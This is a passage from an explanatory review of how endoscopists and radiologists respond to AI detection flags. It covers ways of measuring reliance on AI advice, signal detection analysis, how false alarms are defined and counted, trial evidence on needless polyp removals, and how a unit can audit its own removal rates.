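For the original example this is 12/(18 + 12), again 0.4. However, the vertical bars remove the direction of each movement. The pathologist who went down to 24%, away from the advice, gets 6/(36 + 6), or about 0.14, as if she had moved slightly towards it. If her first estimate matches the advice at 60% and she then changes it to 50%, the normalised weight is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5, the same as if she had moved halfway towards the advice. An average near 0.5 could therefore include such cases, and a researcher should check how many.

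Regression avoids the division by modeling the clinician's final estimates as a weighted sum of their first estimates and the advice, using the weights that fit best across all the cases. But when the clinician and the software respond to the same features, their estimates rise and fall together, which makes the weights hard to separate.

### Remove or leave

An endoscopist either removes a patch of tissue or leaves it, so a study can't measure how far her judgment moves toward the AI's advice. It can instead compare how often she changes her decision after a wrong flag and after a right one.

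In a hypothetical experiment, an endoscopist judges recorded clips without software. In 60 of the clips, she would leave the tissue in place but the software flags it as abnormal. The tissue is normal in 45 of these clips and neoplastic in 15. She then judges them again with the flags visible.

| | Wrong flag (normal tissue) | Right flag (neoplastic tissue) |
|---|---|---|
| Still leaves it | 27 | 3 |
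| Switches to removal | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 45 | 15 |
| Switching rate | 40% | 80% |

She follows correct flags twice as often as wrong ones, so she is using her own eyes as well as the software's output. A single rate would hide this difference, such as the "switch fraction" that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines over all initial disagreements, which here is 30 out of 60, or 50%. The paper therefore also uses two other measures. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects when the advice is right (here 12 out of 15), and "relative self-reliance" is the share of right first answers that a person keeps when the advice is wrong (here 27 out of 45).

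Even with this ability to tell right flags from wrong ones, 18 of her 30 new removals take normal tissue, because wrong flags outnumber right ones. At the nine-to-one stakes used earlier, the 12 neoplasms still far outweigh the 18 needless removals, so switching after 40% of wrong flags can be sensible.

We also can't tell from a switch alone why a clinician made it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed their ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, others said they trusted it more than their first judgement, and the rest gave other or unclear reasons. The split was fairly even. A resident who looks again and finds a missed mass has used the software well, but her change looks the same in the data as that of a colleague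 who simply deferred.

### Negative consultations

The 18 needless removals in the table are negative consultations, where a correct first judgement becomes wrong after wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, lists "over-reliance", "incorrect AI reliance" and "detrimental over-reliance" as other names for the same pattern.

The choice of denominator causes more confusion. Rosbach and colleagues found 38 negative consultations in 560 assessments with AI and reported a rate of about 7%. A negative consultation requires that the AI be wrong and the pathologist initially right, so many of the 560 assessments could not have produced one. Dividing by only the assessments that met both conditions would give a higher rate.

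The difference can be very large. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, asked 22 endoscopists to look for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Their counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions, without and with AI, and include 20 negative consultations. That is 2% of all the pairs. But the endoscopists were right at first and then saw wrong advice in only 70 cases, so they gave up a correct answer in 29% of the cases where the AI could have misled them. (The 9% in the abstract, described there as initially correct diagnoses that became wrong, is something else. According to the detailed counts, it is 11 of the 122 changes of mind, and in all 11 the AI had been right.)

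The same counts give a rough idea of how often endoscopists change their minds for no obvious reason. If we treat each decision as a choice between cancer and no cancer, the AI agreed with the endoscopists' first answer in 724 cases, and they changed it in 16 of those, or 2%. Agreement from the AI probably discourages second thoughts, so the rate without AI could be higher, but it would have to be much higher to explain the 29%.

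The endoscopists switched in 86 of 240 cases (36%) when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. They therefore followed right advice only slightly more often than wrong advice (29%), and they ignored right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The wrong advice included both false alarms and missed cancers, so the 29% doesn't measure the effect of false alarms alone.

### A lower bar for removal

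Signal detection theory separates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case from how much evidence she needs before she acts. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies it to doctors deciding whether to refer patients with possible cancer, and it also applies to an endoscopist deciding which tissue to remove. On average, neoplastic patches look more suspicious to her than normal ones, but the two groups overlap. She removes every patch above a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. If she lowers the criterion, she removes more neoplasms but also more normal tissue.

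Two formulas, which *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* uses for mammograms, capture this:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

*H* is the share of neoplastic patches the clinician removes, and *F* is the share of normal patches she removes. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher *d*′ means she tells the tissues apart better. A lower *c* means she needs less evidence to call tissue abnormal, and a negative *c* means she leans towards calling it abnormal.

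Suppose an endoscopist judges a set of flagged clips with the flags hidden and chooses to remove 70% of the neoplastic patches and 10% of the normal ones. With the flags visible, she chooses to remove 84% and 21%. Her *d*′ is about 1.8 both times, so the flags haven't helped her tell the tissues apart. Her *c* falls from 0.38 to −0.09, which means she now acts on less evidence. Among 100 neoplastic and 1,000 normal patches, she would remove 14 more neoplastic patches and 110 more normal ones with the flags visible.

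Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in how readily people say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with a non-medical task, participants who received AI recommendations were about as accurate overall as participants who used a different design, but they required less evidence before saying yes.

Bayes' rule also gives how far a flag should shift *c*. If the software is three times as likely to flag neoplastic tissue as normal tissue, and the flag adds information beyond what the endoscopist in the example can see, her *c* should fall by (ln 3)/*d*′, which is about 1.1/1.8, or 0.61. She lowered it by 0.47, so she gave the flags slightly too little weight.

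A flag could shift a clinician's decision more than it justifies because of anchoring, but also because of caution about marked tissue in particular. Two of the radiologists in the experiment by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the AI, even if they doubted it was real, because of possible legal consequences. They would act on less suspicion, while their beliefs stayed the same. This also complicates the comparison suggested earlier, of how readily an endoscopist removes doubtful tissue with the software on and off, because fear of having to explain why she ignored a box could make her look anchored.

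### Endoscopists and diagnostic labels

The most detailed evidence from colonoscopy comes from the GI Genius experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. All 21 endoscopists first judged the 504 clips without the AI's labels, then judged the same clips with the labels at least two weeks later. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

Wrong labels did real harm, but the endoscopists followed right ones more. A right label multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while a wrong one divided them by 1.85. An endoscopist who would be right on 70% of some group of lesions by herself would therefore rise to about 89% with right labels and fall to about 56% with wrong ones.

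The clinicians seem to have done this by noticing when the software's label wavered. When they had initially disagreed with the label, they switched to it in 89% of cases where they rated the software's confidence as very high and in 28% where they rated it as very low. Their own confidence made less difference. They switched in 60% of cases where they had been very confident and in 70% where they had very little confidence. This suggests that wrong labels are most dangerous when they stay steady on the screen.

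I doubt that practice explains the gap between right and wrong labels, though it could in principle, since the label always came in the second round. For right and wrong labels to have influenced the endoscopists equally, practice alone would have had to multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4. The whole gain in accuracy was only about that large (an odds ratio of 1.39), so the labels would have added nothing to accuracy despite being right about 85% of the time. The endoscopists also got no feedback between rounds, which makes that much improvement from practice less likely.

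Reverberi and colleagues call the behaviour "Bayesian-like". The direction of the shifts fits that description, because people should give more weight to advice that seems more reliable. However, they did not work out how large each shift should have been, so they can't rule out that clinicians shifted too far.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how clinicians respond when normal tissue is flagged. Every clip showed a real lesion, and the detection box was on the screen in both rounds, so the experiment measured the effect of the label and not of the box. An endoscopist who handles wavering labels well could still be poor at dismissing a steady box on a normal fold.

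### Why acceptance rates can't show anchoring

Studies of live procedures usually don't record what the clinician would have answered without AI. *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Dubois, Jalal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 754 small polyps from 367 patients. During the colonoscopy, the software labelled each polyp as neoplastic or hyperplastic. Before removing the polyp, the endoscopist accepted the label or gave their own diagnosis. Of the labels that endoscopists accepted, 10.9% of the "neoplastic" ones and 31.3% of the "hyperplastic" ones were wrong.

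An endoscopist who accepted a wrong label may have reached the same diagnosis before looking at it. The percentages would be the same if this happened every time and the label had no influence, so they don't show that endoscopists trusted the software too much, even when the label was "hyperplastic".

These figures also don't show how well endoscopists caught the software's errors. Suppose the software in one unit gives 200 "neoplastic" labels, 40 of them wrong, and the endoscopists reject 20 of the wrong labels and accept all the other labels. Of the 180 labels they accept, 20 are wrong, or 11%. In another unit, the software gives 180 such labels, 20 of them wrong, and the endoscopists accept them all. The share of accepted labels that are wrong is again 11%, although the first team caught half the errors and the second caught none.

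The difference between 10.9% and 31.3% may thus reflect the software's accuracy on the two kinds of polyp more than endoscopists' trust in it. A wrong "neoplastic" label encourages endoscopists to remove a harmless polyp, while a wrong "hyperplastic" label can lead them to leave an adenoma in place.

When the endoscopists rejected a correct "hyperplastic" label, they wrongly reclassified the polyp as a sessile serrated lesion 29.5% of the time. Dubois and colleagues see this as a bias towards the more serious diagnosis. Anchoring can't explain these mistakes, because the endoscopists had rejected the label. Caution can, although they may simply have found the two types hard to tell apart.

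To study the AI's influence in live practice, a unit could ask endoscopists to state a diagnosis before the label appears. Doing this in only a sample of procedures would still help.

### Does experience protect?

Kim and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to a false box on normal tissue. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans. A commercial AI had placed false marks on ten of the scans, mostly on harmless loops and branching points. The radiologists rated how likely an aneurysm was and separately recommended any follow-up, so the researchers could distinguish changes in belief from changes in action.

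With the AI, the three least experienced radiologists recommended an MRI scan for 21 falsely marked findings, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced radiologists recommended slightly fewer with the AI. Legal caution alone can't explain the increase, because the less experienced radiologists also rated an aneurysm as more likely when they used the AI. The AI also helped them find real aneurysms, and the share they found rose from 69% to 100%.

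*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with an invented suggestion that they thought came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The experiment compares wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided reading, so the fall in accuracy looks larger than the harm from wrong advice alone.

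The table compares the least and most experienced groups in five experiments. The experiments by Rainey et al., Roser et al. and Reverberi et al. had only two groups each.

| Experiment | What it measured when the AI was wrong | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Falsely marked arteries rated "certainly" free of aneurysm, without and with AI | 63%, 23% | 63%, 63% |
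| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings, with right and wrong advice | 80%, 20% | 82%, 46% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Correct answers, before and after AI | 59%, 49% | 69%, 64% |
| Roser and colleagues | Correct first answers given up | 29% | 28% |
| Reverberi and colleagues | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Experience seems to help in radiology, though only Kim and colleagues found nearly full protection, and their study had three very experienced readers. Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between students and qualified radiographers, but many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable.

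The two endoscopy experiments don't fit this pattern. In Roser and colleagues' study, the experts gave up correct answers about as often as the non-experts did. They also switched to right advice less often, in 28% of cases against 38% for non-experts, so they followed right and wrong advice at the same rate. But there were only four experts, and their 28% for wrong advice comes from 18 cases. In Reverberi and colleagues' experiment, wrong labels harmed the ten experts more than the non-experts, because the experts were more ready to accept wrong "adenoma" labels. With the labels, the non-experts got better at recognising both adenomas and harmless polyps, while the experts improved only on adenomas. A lower criterion for calling a polyp an adenoma would produce the experts' result, whatever the reason for it.

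A unit shouldn't assume that seniority protects its endoscopists from being misled by wrong flags, and familiarity with AI may not protect them either. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), when the AI was inaccurate, clinicians were 63% accurate without its predictions and 53% accurate with them. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether or not the clinicians had used AI before.

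How often clinicians follow a wrong suggestion may depend as much on the kind of tissue as on the clinician. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. The readers may have found the masses harder to judge, as the theory of insufficient adjustment would predict, or been less willing to take a risk with them.

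## How often false alarms end in the removal of normal tissue

Following a wrong AI suggestion in an experiment harms nobody, but in a live colonoscopy it can lead to needless treatment. For a false alarm to have that result, the endoscopist must notice the box on the screen, stop to examine the area, fail to rule out a polyp and remove the tissue. Researchers have counted false alarms and removals of normal tissue, but they have measured much less about the steps in between.

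### Counting the alarms

For *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy* (Hassan, Badalamenti and colleagues, 2020), two expert endoscopists reviewed every false mark that GI Genius made during withdrawal in 40 recordings from a randomised trial of the software. They found an average of 27.3 per colonoscopy, or more than two a minute. The endoscopists in the recordings dismissed nearly all of them at once. They looked more closely at only 1.6 per colonoscopy, about 6%, for an average of 4.8 seconds each, so these closer looks took about eight seconds per examination. *Comparing the number and relevance of false activations* (Anderloni, 2022), a later comparison of two systems, gives a similar figure for one of them, 1.8 false alarms per colonoscopy that needed a closer look.

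Medtronic lent the equipment for the first analysis, and several of its authors were consultants for the company. Hsieh and colleagues doubt the analysis's conclusion that false alarms hardly matter. They point out that it used only 40 recordings, less than 12% of those available, and that examinations with more false alarms also took longer. The second point is weaker than it seems, because a longer examination gives the software more time to produce false alarms.

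The number of false alarms depends heavily on how researchers define one. In the early randomised trials that Hsieh and colleagues reviewed, researchers reported between 0.07 and 0.2 false alarms per colonoscopy. One of those trials used a system similar to one that produced about 26 per colonoscopy in a video analysis. In several of the trials, researchers counted a false alarm only when the system's box stayed on something that the endoscopist judged not to be a polyp. This rule excludes nearly all false alarms, because more than 90% of them last less than half a second.

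Holzwanger, Glissen Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking definitions of false-positive alerts during computer-aided polyp detection in colonoscopy*, compared definitions of a false alarm on the same 62 colonoscopies. The software's specificity (its success at leaving normal tissue unmarked) was 93.2% when they counted boxes that lasted at least half a second, 98.6% with a minimum of one second, and 99.8% with a minimum of two seconds. The error rate fell from 6.8% to 0.2% without any change to the software.

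Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, used an even stricter rule. In their trial of the Pentax system at seven hospitals, they counted an alarm as false only if it lasted more than three seconds on an area that was neither neoplastic nor hyperplastic. Folds were the most common cause.

| Source | What counts as a false alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|
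| Hassan, Badalamenti and colleagues | Every false mark during withdrawal | 27.3 per colonoscopy |
| Maas and colleagues | A false mark that lasts more than three seconds | Mean 4.1 per colonoscopy, median 2 |
| Early trials in Hsieh and colleagues | Often, a lasting box that the endoscopist rejects | 0.07 to 0.2 per colonoscopy |
| Cherubini and Ngo Dinh | Each video frame with a false box | Under 1% of frames |

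At 50 frames a second, a ten-minute withdrawal has 30,000 frames. If 1% of them have false boxes, that is 300 frames, or six seconds of video. These could be dozens of brief flickers or one box that stays on a fold until the endoscopist deals with it.

The few false alarms that can lead to overtreatment are those that last or make the endoscopist stop, roughly two to four per colonoscopy. Endoscopists don't remove tissue because of a box that disappears after a quarter of a second. A more serious problem is that counts based on the endoscopist's own judgment omit the most relevant cases, those in which she removes normal tissue. If she mistakes a marked fold for a polyp and removes it, she will record the box as correct, and the error will appear only if someone checks the pathology report.

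### What endoscopists do when a mark appears

*Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-supported Continuous Interactions* (van Berkel, Opie and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed experiment on the step between alarm and decision. The researchers showed 14 ten-second clips from real colonoscopies to 21 endoscopists (seven consultants, 11 registrars and three nurse endoscopists). They added a circle to every clip to imitate a detection system. In six clips the circle followed a laboratory-confirmed polyp, obvious in three and subtle in three. In the other eight it followed bubbles, mucus, a diverticulum or a wrinkled stretch of wall, with two clips of each.

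Participants moved backwards and forwards through each clip with the joystick of a games controller, which stood in for the endoscope. They pressed one button if they thought the circled object was a polyp and another if they thought it wasn't.

The participants slowed down almost as soon as a circle appeared, after 0.5 seconds when it marked a polyp and 0.3 seconds when it marked something else. They stayed slow for longer when there was a polyp. Van Berkel and colleagues conclude that marks slow endoscopists down whatever they mark. That is plausible, but the participants were told to judge the circled object, so they had a reason to slow down whenever a circle appeared. The study also had no clips without circles for comparison.

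Participants took an average of 19.4 seconds after the circle first appeared to reach a correct decision and 27.1 seconds to reach a wrong one, though individual times varied widely. The wrong decisions include both polyps that participants dismissed and normal tissue that they called a polyp, so the 27.1-second average doesn't measure how long people took to accept a false alarm. Difficult clips probably caused both the delays and the mistakes, since decision times and accuracy both varied with what the circle marked. The difference in times therefore doesn't mean that thinking for longer caused the mistakes.

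Endoscopists who had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies decided about as quickly as the others. Participants gave an answer in 263 of the 294 viewings and switched answers in only six. They misclassified 14.1% of the clips that contained a polyp, but the paper shows their errors on false marks only in a chart.

After each clip, participants chose what they would do next in a real colonoscopy. The table gives the share of viewings in which they chose each of the four most common actions. Enhanced imaging means changing the light or image processing to bring out the surface pattern.

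| Circled object | Look more closely | Wash | Add gas | Enhanced imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles | 74% | 88% | 17% | 36% |
| Mucus | 83% | 88% | 19% | 48% |
| Diverticulum | 55% | 31% | 29% | 36% |
| Wrinkled wall | 88% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Obvious polyp | 76% | 59% | 22% | 92% |
| Subtle polyp | 90% | 76% | 41% | 86% |

These choices are mostly sensible. Participants wanted to wash away bubbles and mucus and flatten wrinkles with gas, and they chose enhanced imaging mainly for real polyps. But they wanted a closer look at wrinkled wall almost as often as at a subtle polyp. This fits the evidence that folds are the most troublesome kind of false alarm.

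In the experiment, endoscopists classified marked tissue and said what they would do next. Removal wasn't among the options, so the experiment didn't measure whether they would have cut the tissue out. An endoscopist who called a wrinkled fold a polyp on the video might well have changed her mind after adding gas to flatten it.

### Removals with and without the software

Randomised trials directly compare how much non-neoplastic tissue endoscopists remove with and without computer-aided detection software. Hassan and Repici (2023), in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, pooled 21 trials with 18,232 patients. Endoscopists removed 0.52 non-neoplastic polyps per colonoscopy with the software and 0.34 without it. The difference of 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.26) is one extra removal in every five or six colonoscopies. They rate the certainty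 of this evidence as low.

Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, pooled 44 trials with 36,201 cases and found almost two extra non-neoplastic removals per ten colonoscopies. The two analyses must share many trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Soleymanjahi and colleagues also found about 2.2 extra adenomas per ten colonoscopies, so endoscopists removed nearly one extra non-neoplastic polyp for each extra adenoma. At the nine-to-one stakes used earlier, the benefit would far outweigh the harm. But the number of advanced neoplasms, which are the most likely to matter, hardly changed (0.16 against 0.15 per colonoscopy), so the benefit of a typical extra adenoma may be small.

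If all 0.18 extra removals followed false alarms, endoscopists would remove tissue after about one in nine of the alarms they stopped for, and one in 150 of all alarms. The share that ends in the removal of normal lining is probably lower, because many of the extra specimens are hyperplastic polyps, where the box correctly marked a growth. However, 0.18 is a net difference, so false alarms could cause more removals than it suggests if endoscopists also leave some folds they would otherwise have removed because no box appears.

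Recent trials in places where endoscopists already find many adenomas show little or no rise in non-neoplastic polypectomy. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people in Taiwan and found rates of 4.6% with the software and 4.1% without it. A trial of 1,373 people, reported as a conference abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, found rates of 14.7% and 13.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio in the second trial ran from 0.82 to 1.50, so its data are compatible with a substantial increase.

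The software may affect trainees more. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, includes a trial by Lau and colleagues in which the non-neoplastic resection rate was 52.1% with the software and 35.0% without it, a much larger rise than in the trials with experienced endoscopists. The rates without the software were 4.1%, 13.4% and 35.0% in the three trials, and patients probably didn't differ that much. The endoscopists probably had different habits about what to remove, and the researchers may have counted different things.

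*Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* summarises an Australian study with a historical control group. After the unit added the software to an enhanced-imaging mode, the non-neoplastic share of removed polyps rose from 16.6% to 27%. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because patients, staff and equipment may also have changed between the two periods.

### The missing count of normal lining

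No trial appears to report normal lining separately from hyperplastic polyps, and both meta-analyses count "non-neoplastic polyps". Hsieh and colleagues found that in four of the six early trials, endoscopists took significantly more biopsies of non-neoplastic polyps with the software, typically about twice as many. However, they also found that the trial researchers had grouped hyperplastic and inflammatory polyps together. Researchers also use the category loosely. For example, Van Berkel and colleagues describe the non-neoplastic resections in one trial as removal of non-polyp tissue, although non-neoplastic tissue includes hyperplastic polyps.

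In the study by Maas and colleagues, endoscopists found 299 polyps in 250 patients with the software and 270 polyps in 247 patients without it. Adenomas accounted for 165 and 163 of these, and sessile serrated lesions for 76 and 46. That leaves 58 other polyps with the software and 61 without it, or 0.23 and 0.25 per colonoscopy. The extra polyps found with the software were therefore nearly all serrated lesions, which endoscopists have good reason to remove. But Maas and colleagues counted only polyps that a pathologist had confirmed, so neither total would include a normal fold that an endoscopist had removed.

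Newer research doesn't necessarily fill the gap. The three sources below cover in detail what the software helps endoscopists find, but contain very little about what they remove needlessly. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 trials, compares systems by how well they help endoscopists find adenomas and sessile serrated lesions. Another 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy*, lists detection and withdrawal time as its planned outcomes. A Spanish trial with 3,213 participants collected no data on false alarms, according to *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*.

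### What a needless removal costs

Removing normal tissue exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding and perforation for no benefit. Serious complications are rare when the tissue is only a few millimetres across, which makes them difficult to study. If about half of the patients in Hassan and Repici's analysis had the software, the 21 trials contain only about 1,600 extra non-neoplastic removals. A complication that occurred once in 2,000 removals would have about a 45% chance of not appearing in any of them. A finding of no rise in complications in these trials would therefore be weak evidence that needless removals are safe.

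The time lost to false alarms is a smaller problem. Inspection took about half a minute longer with the software in Hassan and Repici's analysis. False alarms took about eight seconds in the recordings that Hassan, Badalamenti and colleagues studied, so most of the extra half minute was probably spent on other things, such as examining real polyps.

A unit that does 5,000 colonoscopies a year and sees the average rise of 0.18 non-neoplastic specimens per colonoscopy would send about 900 extra specimens to the laboratory, which has to process every one. Units can offset some of this extra work by leaving harmless polyps in place, but perhaps not much. *Environmental impact of computer-aided diagnosis in colonoscopy* analysed colonoscopies in 1,134 people in Japan, Norway and the UK. Software that labels the type of polyp reduced the number of specimens from 1,343 to 1,278, about 5%, and the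 number of wire snares from 567 to 543.

The number and type of polyps that an endoscopist removes help determine when the patient should return. Hsu and colleagues found that the software led to more frequent follow-up because endoscopists found more tiny adenomas among people whose stool test had been positive. Removing normal lining after a false alarm shouldn't shorten the time until the next colonoscopy, although the patient may spend a week or two wondering what the laboratory will find.

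### Seeing more, or believing the box

The simplest explanation for the extra removals is that the software helps endoscopists see more growths of every kind. Most harmless polyps are small and easy to miss, like many adenomas, so an endoscopist who finds more adenomas should also find more harmless polyps. She could therefore remove more of them without changing how she judges any given polyp.

The pooled figures partly support this. In the analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, adenomas per colonoscopy rose by 26%, from 0.78 to 0.98. Total polyps per colonoscopy rose by 25%, from 1.27 to 1.59, according to an MDedge news report on the analysis. Subtracting the adenomas shows that other polyps rose by about 24%, nearly the same rate, though this is approximate because different trials may have reported each outcome. In Hassan and Repici's analysis, non-neoplastic removals rose by 53%,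 much more than we would expect from a general improvement in detection. But endoscopists working without help disproportionately miss tiny polyps, which are more often harmless, so an uneven rise could also happen without a change in judgement.

Comparing trials gives better evidence. In the trials by Hsu and colleagues and by Maas and colleagues, and in the conference abstract, the software brought no clear overall gain in adenoma detection, and endoscopists removed about as many harmless polyps as before. False boxes presumably appeared in all three. If they were the main reason for needless removals, we would expect removals to rise even where adenoma detection stayed level. This favours "seeing more" over anchoring, but not decisively, because the endoscopists in these trials were good at finding adenomas and may have been good at dismissing false boxes for the same reasons. An early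 trial by Repici and colleagues is also an exception to the pattern of adenoma detection and needless removals rising together. Van Berkel and colleagues report that expert endoscopists in that trial found significantly more adenomas with the software but did not remove significantly more non-neoplastic tissue.

Better detection also can't explain the removal of a normal fold, because there is no growth to detect. Some other factor must lead the clinician from suspecting a growth to deciding to remove the tissue.

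In the still-image comparison described earlier, Lei and colleagues found that experienced endoscopists wrongly suspected polyps about as often overall as the software did. Folds caused most of the false marks for both, though the endoscopists also marked bubbles, reflections and liquid. The software therefore adds to the false alarms that endoscopists already raise themselves. Their own false alarms help to explain why endoscopists working without software remove 0.34 non-neoplastic polyps per colonoscopy.

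Lei and colleagues also asked the endoscopists to mark confident and tentative suspicions in different colours. The endoscopists made confident marks on only 1.5% of the polyp-free images and tentative marks on about 13%. They also marked about 13% of the real polyps tentatively. A tentative mark by these experienced endoscopists on a still image therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it gave almost no information about whether a polyp was present.

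In practice the endoscopist would move closer and could usually tell whether the tissue was normal. If she were still unsure, a box on the same fold could easily influence her decision through anchoring, justified updating or caution. Lei and colleagues see the closer look as the purpose of many false alarms. They distinguish alarms that anyone can reject at a glance from those that deserve inspection even if the tissue turns out to be normal. That is a reasonable defence of the box as a prompt to look, but it doesn't address cases where the endoscopist looks, remains unsure and removes the tissue.

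### Habit and fear of blame

Some endoscopists remove every polyp they see. They did this before the software arrived, so the habit can't cause a rise in removals by itself, but it means they remove every extra harmless polyp they notice. Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues (2026), in *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, surveyed 476 endoscopists in early 2023. About 68% said they would be willing to leave a tiny polyp at the lower end of the bowel based on its appearance, and about 19% said they would not. Endoscopists may remove more of these polyps in practice than their survey answers suggest.

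Endoscopists may also remove flagged tissue for fear of blame, a fear that two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment described. If an endoscopist wrongly ignores a box, somebody may be able to find the warning on the recording, but she is unlikely to face a complaint for removing normal lining.

In the survey by Ahmad and colleagues, 47% of the endoscopists were concerned about liability for AI-related errors, and 56% thought the endoscopist should be responsible for them. About 41% expected the software to lead to unnecessary removals, while 33% did not. These concerns are common, but the figures don't show that they change what endoscopists remove. The liability question didn't specify the type of error, so some respondents may have been thinking of harm from following bad advice. Only 38% had used AI in clinical practice.

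One of the nurse endoscopists in the experiment by van Berkel and colleagues said she would be uneasy about disregarding a marked area in case she was wrong, and would inspect it until she was satisfied that the machine was mistaken. This sounds more like self-doubt than fear of a lawsuit, and it could reflect either caution or anchoring.

An experiment could separate fear of blame from the other explanations by varying whether anyone else will know about the box. Endoscopists would judge the same marked clips under two conditions, one in which a later reviewer will see the box and one in which no record of it will remain. If they chose removal more often in the first condition, at the same stated probability of neoplasm, that would point to fear of blame. Anchoring should be about equally strong in both conditions, because the endoscopists see the box either way.

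### A trial with deliberately false boxes

One trial of anchoring in live practice came close to the experiment with uninformative boxes described earlier. Van Berkel and colleagues summarise this double-blind trial, which Wang and colleagues ran in 1,010 patients. Endoscopists used real detection software in 508 colonoscopies and a sham system in the other 502. The researchers had trained the sham system to put boxes on things that merely resemble polyps, such as bubbles and wrinkled bowel wall, so that endoscopists would not know which system they had. The endoscopists found more adenomas with the real system.

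The sham boxes weren't random, and the endoscopists didn't know the boxes were useless, so they had some reason to take them seriously. A bigger limitation for this question is that both groups saw boxes. False boxes could have caused needless removals in both groups, and comparing the two would then hide part of the effect. With a third group that saw no boxes, researchers could have measured the harm from false boxes directly by checking whether the sham group's specimens included more normal lining than the third group's. They would still have needed the endoscopists' stated probabilities to separate anchoring from caution.

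Better detection of small polyps and the habit of removing them probably account for most of the extra non-neoplastic removals in the trials. Anchoring and fear of blame more plausibly explain the removal of normal folds, but nobody has counted those removals properly. The large rise among trainees fits several of the explanations, since trainees miss more polyps without AI and may also be more easily swayed by it.

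### How a unit can audit itself

A unit can find out whether its endoscopists remove more non-neoplastic tissue after it adopts the software. The basic measure is the number of non-neoplastic specimens per colonoscopy, including colonoscopies in which the endoscopist removed nothing. The unit compares this figure from before and after adoption.

The number of non-neoplastic polyps removed per colonoscopy is a better measure than their share of all removed polyps, which the Australian study used. Suppose endoscopists remove 40 adenomas and 20 harmless polyps in 100 colonoscopies before adopting AI, and 60 adenomas and 30 harmless polyps afterwards. The share stays at one third, although needless removals have risen by half. The share can also rise when the number of harmless polyps is constant, because patients happen to have fewer adenomas.

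The audit needs enough procedures to distinguish a real change from chance. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently, the number of colonoscopies needed in each period is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)^2}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average numbers of non-neoplastic removals per colonoscopy before and after adoption. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. For a rise from 0.35 to 0.50, close to the average in the trials, *n* = 7.84 × 0.85 / 0.0225, or about 300 colonoscopies per period.

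Real counts usually vary more than the Poisson model assumes, because some patients have many polyps and most have few or none. The required number of colonoscopies grows in proportion to the ratio of the variance to the mean, so if the variance is twice the mean, the unit needs about 600 per period. The unit can check this ratio in its own records before it starts.

A busy unit can reach these numbers within months, but a single endoscopist often can't. With 100 colonoscopies in each period, the audit would reliably detect a rise from 0.35 only if the new figure were about 0.63 or higher. If the unit tests 20 endoscopists separately, it should expect about one apparently significant change by chance. Figures for individual endoscopists are still worth collecting, because a rise confined to two or three people calls for a different response from a rise across the unit, but the unit shouldn't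 draw conclusions from them without further discussion.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial at three clinics, has a useful design. Each endoscopist aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using the software, 100 while using it and 100 after the clinic took it away. Each endoscopist served as their own control, so differences in skill between endoscopists couldn't produce a false result. The third phase helps to rule out other causes, such as new endoscopes or a different mix of patients. If the software caused more needless removals, they should become less common again once it is gone, unless the endoscopists have picked up a lasting habit.

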